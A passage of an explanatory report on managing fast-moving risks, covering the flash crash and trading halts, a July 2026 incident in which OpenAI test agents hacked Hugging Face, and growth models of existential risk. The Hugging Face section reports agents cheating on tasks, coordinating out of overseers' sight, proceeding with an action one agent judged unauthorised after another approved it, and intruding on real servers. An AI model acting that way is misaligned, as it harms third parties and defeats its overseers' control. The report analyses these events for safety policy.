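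The timing is good evidence that the pause caused the recovery, because the price had been falling for over four minutes and stopped falling at the pause. A single recovery can't prove it, though, since such low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. The market also did not fully return to normal. According to FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee*, there were still far fewer orders waiting in the E-mini than before the crash. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news. A pause gives people time to notice that a price is wrong, so it doesn't help when the price is falling because of bad news that is true.

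Pauses also made the crash worse in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp fall so that staff could check what was happening. Some staff feared a disaster they hadn't heard about yet, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market. The exchange's pause had stopped buyers and sellers together, but the firms' pauses removed many buyers while investors' sell orders kept arriving. As a result, some shares in large companies sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm that used it, but together they had the kind of effect that Perrow warned about.

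Regulators responded by introducing trading halts for individual shares. They also revised the older rules for the whole market, which now stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again if it falls by 13%. The SEC published a review by a working group, which concluded that these market-wide halts had calmed trading without causing harm.

Market-wide halts worked less well in China, which introduced them in January 2016. Traders apparently rushed to sell before a halt could trap them, and trading ended early on two of the first four days. Regulators then suspended the scheme. People can design a halt without forecasting a particular crash, but they have to foresee how traders will react to the halt.

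### Disputes over what caused the crash

The mutual fund's manager, Waddell & Reed, denied that its order had disrupted the market, pointing out in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the day's trading. That comparison is misleading, because most of that trading came from people who repeatedly bought and sold the same contracts. In the 13 minutes before the pause, longer-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. The fund's program sold 35,000, so without it there would have been no imbalance if everyone else had traded the same way.

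Others thought the regulators had settled on one seller too quickly. Euromoney's *Securities trading* asked why they had not identified whoever sold 3,000 contracts at a critical moment. Varma's *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* found plenty of graphs in the official account but few convincing explanations. Even Chilton (2010), a member of one of the two agencies, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". In a 2014 draft of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

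In 2015 American prosecutors said that Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, had also contributed to the 2010 flash crash. He later pleaded guilty to misleading other traders by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could have seen the crash coming. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by David Easley and colleagues, who found an abnormal imbalance between buying and selling in the hours before it. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko later calculated that this measure of imbalance had peaked only after the crash. The exchange's computers stopped the fall, which did not require resolving either dispute.

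### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

During an OpenAI test in July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could find security flaws, so it gave them fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model.

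OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to its records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

It began when one agent asked for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined the board, after which growth slowed. Their messages made the board more useful to the next agent that found it, the kind of amplifying feedback described in step 1. If "a few hours" means four, the number of agents doubled about every 40 minutes in that time, and under the simple control equation a correction would have needed to arrive within about an hour.

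OpenAI had not expected the agents to communicate. The agents also divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. One agent hesitated because it considered an action unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted its approval. A few agents refused to take part.

The reason for the attack would have been hard to guess. Many agents had already found their answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, which is serious but nowhere near a catastrophe.

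### Warnings that nobody acted on in time

OpenAI's technical report describes three warnings before the attack.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an earlier message board, and agents with internet access they should not have had | The leaders who handled later alerts did not realise how important this was |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents in the same kind of test | They decided that the test did not need to stop |
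| 5 July | An alert after agents overloaded an internal service | They repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity | They stopped the test and discovered the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents first broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert and eight days before the alert that stopped them. Hugging Face discovered the break-in and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible.

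The way the agents interacted fits Perrow's idea of complexity. But staff had weeks to respond to the early signs, so tight coupling does not explain why they failed to prevent the attack. Their failure looks more like Hopkins's account of Three Mile Island, in which people had already seen a similar failure but the knowledge did not reach those who needed it. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signs should have led to a quicker response, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

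Staff knew in June that agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI's systems, but that is different from knowing that hundreds would attack another company. Even one of the outside investigators describes being surprised in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But staff did not need to foresee the attack to have a reason to stop the test in June.

OpenAI has since paused some of its training and changed its rules. It now requires automatic monitoring of the reasoning that its more capable models write out while using tools in training and tests. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like a trading halt, this rule doesn't require anyone to forecast what the agents will do next. It would have helped on 27 June only if someone had classed that alert as severe.

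OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate would be more informative alongside the monitoring's false alarm rate. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task looks impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

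The outside investigation did not check OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, concentrated on the week of the attack, and let OpenAI remove confidential information from their report. METR, where two of them work, wants outsiders to investigate the root causes of such incidents and says this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests.

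### Complexity theory applied to AI

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had described this kind of incident more than a year earlier, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They warned that groups of AI agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single agent has, and they listed attacks by swarms of agents among the risks. They also warned that errors which are tolerable in one system could compound in a network, and that systems which adapt to one another could produce dangerous feedback loops. Their warning was specific enough to justify watching for unauthorised communication between agents, though they did not predict the company, test or month.

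When Hammond and colleagues wrote, much of their evidence was analogy. For compounding errors, they cited the flash crash, failures that spread through connected networks, and the mathematical games in which Sanders, Farmer and Galla found chaos. None of these involved modern AI agents, which Hammond and colleagues acknowledged were still rarely used in groups. The AI teams that played the beer game and the attack on Hugging Face now provide direct evidence that interacting agents can amplify a disturbance, but neither case shows chaos. Testing for it would take something like Music Lab's parallel worlds, with many copies of the same group of agents starting from almost identical conditions.

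*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) makes the broader claim that AI systems share several properties with ecosystems, cities and financial markets. Some of its examples are well supported. Models can get worse when they train on other models' text, though this depends on the circumstances. Models that write insecure code also tend to behave badly in unrelated ways, such as giving malicious advice.

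They also argue that dependence on a few large models makes failures more likely to happen together. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI system with a 1% chance of a serious fault each year. On average, one hospital a year will have a fault, whether the systems are independent or identical. But the chance that all 100 fail in the same year is practically zero if the systems are independent, and could be as high as 1% if they all run the same model. Nobody has measured how closely the failures of real AI systems are linked.

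The comparison between AI and freezing water is weaker. Kolt and colleagues suggest that new abilities appear suddenly as models grow, much as water suddenly turns to ice as it cools. They note that OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, while earlier models had solved only 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected such problems to resist AI for several years. That was a failure of foresight, but a jump in scores does not require a sudden change inside the model. If a problem has ten steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves about 3% of such problems. At 90% per step, it solves about 35%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because of this kind of all-or-nothing scoring, and that finer measurements show steadier progress.

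Their examples of disasters that spread through infrastructure are mostly hypothetical. They describe an AI system that controls the water that cools data centres running other AI systems, so one fault could damage both. This is plausible because power cuts and internet failures have already made each other worse, but they report no case in which AI caused such a chain.

Kolt and colleagues also criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk partly by whether harm is "reasonably foreseeable". They think this largely ignores how unpredictably failures spread. They want regulators to act early, before they fully understand a danger, and to change the rules as they learn more. Acting early will lead to more false alarms, but some would do little harm. If OpenAI had stopped the June test for a few days and the agents had turned out to be harmless, the false alarm would only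 have delayed its work.

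## Models of whether more intelligence lowers or raises the risk

Clever people wrote both the trading programs that caused the flash crash and the rule that stopped it. Step 4 of the pessimists' argument is that more intelligence, human or artificial, cannot give people enough time to prevent every catastrophe and may leave them less time.

More intelligence lowers the risk if it lengthens the prediction horizon or shortens the response delay. It can also supply better defences, such as vaccines and secure software, before people need them. But faster invention and more damaging mistakes with powerful tools can shorten *g*, the time a harm takes to become a catastrophe, which raises the risk. Intelligence can also produce systems that nobody understands well enough to correct.

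Intelligence probably won't speed up everything equally. If it did, these effects would roughly balance. For example, if a harm becomes catastrophic in 24 months, and scientists need six months to design a remedy and a government needs another six to adopt it, the remedy is in place a year before the catastrophe. If AI makes the harm and the scientists four times as fast, the harm becomes catastrophic in six months. The scientists then need only six weeks, but the government still needs six months, so the remedy comes six weeks too late.

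In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Governments could act faster by letting machines make more decisions, as stock exchanges do with trading halts, but a machine with that much authority would be a new source of risk.

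### Danger from waiting and danger from moving

Whether speed is dangerous depends partly on the kind of risk. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk grows the longer people stay in some condition, such as a world with thousands of nuclear missiles ready to launch. People incur a step risk once, when they introduce something new, such as the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

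A state risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 9.5% over 100 years. If faster progress brought the world to safety in 50 years, the total would be only about 4.9%. Faster progress doesn't reduce a step risk in this way. If a new kind of machine has a 5% chance of destroying civilisation when someone first switches it on, switching it on 50 years earlier leaves the risk at 5%.

Hurrying can make a step riskier if safety work needs calendar time. For example, if the risk starts at 20% and halves with every five years of research before the launch, it is 10% for a launch after five years and 5% for a launch after ten.

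Deciding when to adopt a risky new technology is hardest when it would end an existing danger. Suppose the existing danger carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. Waiting 100 years and then adopting the technology at a 5% risk gives a total risk of about 14.0%. Waiting only 50 years, but adopting it at a 10% risk because the work was rushed, gives about 14.4%. A slightly different estimate of either risk could reverse the ranking.

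### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for becoming richer. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. People can stop using AI at any time, keep what they have gained and face no further risk.

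If another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of losing everything, the risk is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones estimates that it is currently worth about six times a year's consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer because they have more to lose.

How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra money loses value. If doubling people's consumption halves the value of a further dollar, they should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich if they survived but carry a 33% risk of extinction. If doubling consumption cuts the value of a further dollar to a quarter, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start in either case.

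People should accept more risk if AI also cures diseases. Someone who valued every future year equally would take up to a 50% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining life expectancy. Most people care less about distant years, which lowers that limit, but longer life is still a much better reason to take the risk than extra consumption for people who already have plenty.

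### Why faster growth might be safer

Jones's trade-off depends on his model's assumption that stopping is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead start from a world that already has dangerous technologies. They consider only existential catastrophes, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, which are far worse than this report's threshold of a million deaths.

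In their first model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, which keeps rising. If *X* is the sum of the yearly risks over all future time, the chance that civilisation survives is

e^(−*X*).

Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year for 50 years, then 0.3% a year for another 50, and then zero. These annual risks add up to an *X* of 0.2, which gives a total risk of about 18%. If technology moves twice as fast, each phase lasts half as long, so *X* is 0.1 and the total risk is about 9.5%.

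Speeding up may look worse to the people alive at the time. In this example, doubling the speed raises the risk over the first 50 years from 4.9% to 9.5%, because the more dangerous phase begins sooner. In a presentation of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner called this a possible "illusion of risky growth", but acknowledged that anyone who cares mainly about the near future has a reason to slow down.

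In this model, technological stagnation eventually leads to catastrophe if it leaves any constant risk in place. A risk of 0.1% a year gives an even chance of catastrophe within about 690 years and makes it certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924. The world might be safer at first, but people would have to live through the century's nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were repeated enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

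The first model offers no reason to expect that the dangerous phase will end. Their second model does, because richer societies can afford more safety. New technology always raises the risk, but people can lower it by giving up some consumption. In one version of their formula, the yearly risk is proportional to

*Ax*²,

where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep. If *A* quadruples and people keep everything, the risk quadruples. If they keep half, the risk returns to its old level and they still consume twice as much as before. If they keep a quarter, they consume the same as before and the risk falls by three-quarters.

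As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they should eventually give up enough consumption for the risk of catastrophe to fall. The risk therefore rises at first and later declines, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. If the value people place on extra consumption falls fast enough, the total risk stays below 100%, and faster growth reduces it by bringing the safer period forward.

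Critics doubt that societies behave like this. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an early draft treated consumption as the cause of the risk, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids the problem because it has technology raise the risk directly.

A more serious objection, from a comment reproduced in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Von Neumann had the same fear. A further reason for doubt is that the United States did very little about leaded petrol for four decades, even though it was one of the richest countries in the world.

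If AI systems run the economy, they may not respond to new dangers either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if an AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth is causing a danger, the AI may underestimate the risk and fail to reduce it. Step 2 of the pessimists' argument is a problem for all of these models, because a planner cannot balance consumption against a danger that nobody has noticed.

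### The assumption that decides the answer

Faster technology is safer in these models if safety measures keep pace with technology, and can be disastrous if they keep pace with the calendar. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this with a case in which technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k* after *t* years, while safety measures divide the risk by (1 + *t*)² regardless of how fast technology grows. If the yearly risk starts at 1%, its sum over all time is

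0.01/(1 − *k*)

as long as *k* is less than 1. The total risk is about 2% when *k* is 0.5 and about 9.5% when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and catastrophe is certain. Better vaccines may well keep pace with technology, while treaties and court cases probably follow the calendar.

The effect of speed on step risks depends mainly on whether taking several steps at once is more dangerous. Doubling the speed means taking the same steps in half the time. If each experiment is equally dangerous however many others are under way, the total risk doesn't change. But if the same few inspectors have to watch twice as many experiments at once, each one may become more dangerous.

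Consider the case where doubling the speed doubles the total step risk. Let *a* be the total state risk at today's speed, *b* the total step risk, and *s* the new speed as a multiple of today's. For small risks, the total is about

*a*/*s* + *bs*,

which is lowest when *s* = √(*a*/*b*). If *a* is 10% and *b* is 5%, the safest speed is about 1.4 times today's. If *a* is only 1%, it is less than half of today's. Nobody has measured either number well enough to choose between these answers.

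Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion has become more cautious. In 2024 they wrote that acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly or acceleration contributes directly to the risk. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they conclude that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". They add, in a passage from that version quoted in *Strategy* (2026), that the safest rate can be finite but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. A positive rate can still be well below today's, as in the second example.

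Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies only when every technology speeds up together. AI companies are speeding up one technology much more than the rest, a case that Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their first model does not cover. They also say that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the overall speed of technological development.

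### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that there is reason to fear any continued technological progress. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Nuclear weapons in fact need rare materials and large factories, but physicists in 1930 could not have known that.

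Bostrom's hypothesis is that if invention continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition. In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing forbidden things, no authority can make all countries cooperate, and at least a few people would cause mass destruction if they could. Bostrom did not claim to know that it is true. He considered remedies including constant surveillance of everyone and far stronger global government, and acknowledged that these could lead to tyranny.

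If each major invention has a one in 1,000 chance of being a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one black ball in 1,000 inventions is about 63%. This calculation treats the draws as independent, but critics reply that earlier inventions can make later ones less dangerous. A cheap way to make a deadly virus is less threatening if excellent vaccines already exist. If each invention made the next one 1% less likely to be a black ball, the chance of ever drawing one would be about 9.5%, even with endless invention.

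Surveillance could work without anyone predicting which person would build a bomb, so Bostrom's remedy is partly an argument against step 3. But the police would have to know what to look for. Bostrom also described inventions with a hidden danger, such as an experiment that accidentally destroys the world, and watching for criminals would not prevent those disasters. Surveillance could also increase the danger, because a single government with that much power could impose one mistake on the whole world.

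### AI that speeds up AI research

The growth models treat the speed of technology as given, but AI can now help improve AI, creating an amplifying feedback loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong this loop would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers.

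The loop has three links. More research effort leads to more efficient algorithms, which lead to more capable AI, which adds to research effort. Each link has an estimated elasticity, the percentage by which its output changes when its input changes by 1%. Progress accelerates on its own if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1.

For the first link, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives an elasticity of 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points, so the second elasticity is about 6.5 in their units. The third elasticity must then be more than 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index must increase research productivity by at least 15%.

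Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that gives an estimated increase of about 9% a point, compounded. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to meet the threshold.

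Both numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If that figure were used and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and that the gain per point is rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

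The laboratories' own figures, which Cunningham and colleagues collected, all point towards faster research, but none of them measures it directly.

| Company | Reported figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff estimate that AI makes them about 4 times as productive | Staff are judging their own work |
| Anthropic | Engineers merged about 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | More code is not the same as more progress |
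| Anthropic | An AI model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 | The company tested its own product |
| OpenAI | The share of research computing spent on AI coding grew 100-fold in six months | Spending is not a result |

Self-reports of how much AI helps are especially suspect. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much AI helps them.

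METR has also tested AI on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By early 2026, people had made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, but they made only small contributions. The test was hard because experts had already improved the record so many times, so the models might do better on problems that have had less attention.

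This fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares AI agents to robots that help people pick apples but so far reach only the low-hanging fruit. The loop could also stall because some parts of research don't speed up. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments on scarce computers, even instant coding would only double the speed of research. AI might also become excellent at tasks a computer can grade, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at anything else.

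Even a loop that falls short of the threshold can shorten *g*. At 9% per point, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to reach the threshold. In a simple version of the model where research effort from other sources keeps growing steadily, algorithms would eventually improve more than twice as fast as without the loop.

The speed of progress may also be a poor warning sign. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly improvements feed into the next generation of AI with how quickly further progress gets harder. In this model, development can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and it can be very fast without being self-amplifying.

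### Slowing the most capable AI

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6–12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed first placing outside evaluators permanently in each company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally reaching an agreement that includes countries such as China.

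His claim about the cause doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because a feedback loop can speed up research without sustaining itself. METR notes that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything between slight feedback and AI that improves itself without human help, so two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it has begun.

Amodei's case assumes that people can foresee the kind of harm but need time to learn how to prevent it. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but doesn't estimate by how much. He also argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. In the terms of the growth models, he thinks safety depends on both the level of technology and the passage of time. The best time to slow down would then be when models are capable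 enough for researchers to learn from but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and someone would have to recognise when they reach that stage.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also argued that the risk of disaster isn't fixed, as in a roll of the dice, but depends on how carefully companies train and test their models. This is a fair criticism of any model that assumes a constant 5% risk per step, including the simple ones above.

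In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. They apply Yudkowsky's point about Kasparov to a conflict between a superintelligence and humanity. Their case also requires knowing that the superintelligence's goals would be incompatible with human survival, which many researchers dispute.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), political communication scholar Dave Karpf agrees that a race between companies is dangerous but objects to letting them set the pace. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. There is reason to share his concern even if Amodei is sincere, because in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a developer that bears only part of the harm from a disaster pushes development too far.

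A slowdown also has to include work that the public never sees. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from a model that OpenAI had not released.

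Governments are an even bigger obstacle. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. Chinese officials have some reason for suspicion, because Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Von Neumann expected this kind of disagreement to defeat any worldwide ban.

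### Relying on slow adoption, defence or speed

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will change the world fast enough that it needs to be slowed down. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them are separate processes, and that adoption usually takes decades. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people can foresee little, and they want policies that make society more resilient whatever happens. They distrust drastic measures based on speculative forecasts.

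There is some evidence that AI adoption is slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But slow adoption protects only against harms that spread through ordinary use. The attack on Hugging Face came before any customer had adopted the main model involved, and criminals can use AI without the kind of reorganization a factory may need.

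Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) for speeding up defensive technology first, such as secure software, air filters and early detection of epidemics. Some of these work even if nobody knows what the next threat will be. If each person with a new airborne disease infects three others, cleaner air that prevents 70% of infections lowers that number to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out whichever virus caused it.

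Buterin's approach still requires enough foresight to tell defensive technologies from offensive ones. An air filter is easy to classify, but an AI system that finds security flaws is hard to classify because it can help someone fix software or attack it. Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, but Buterin only needs to find some that clearly favour defence. Besides promoting defensive technologies, he suggested in 2025 that governments develop the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

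Some people oppose a slowdown because they think speed is the best protection. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post subtitled "the solution to AI risk", uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model to suggest that faster progress may be safer. The model doesn't justify that subtitle, since its main result is about speeding up all technologies together under good policy.

The physicist David Deutsch gave a more general argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Like Popper, he thinks nobody can foresee what people will discover, so the worst dangers may be ones nobody has thought of. He concludes that societies should create knowledge and wealth quickly so that they can deal with surprises. A society that stopped progress to avoid foreseeable dangers would be helpless against the others.

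Deutsch therefore accepts much of step 2 but draws the opposite conclusion about speed. His argument works well for a new disease, where each year of medical progress beforehand improves the chance of a cure. It works less well when the research itself causes the danger, because faster research then brings both the unforeseen danger and the means to deal with it sooner. It fails if the first mistake kills everyone, because nobody is left to learn from it.
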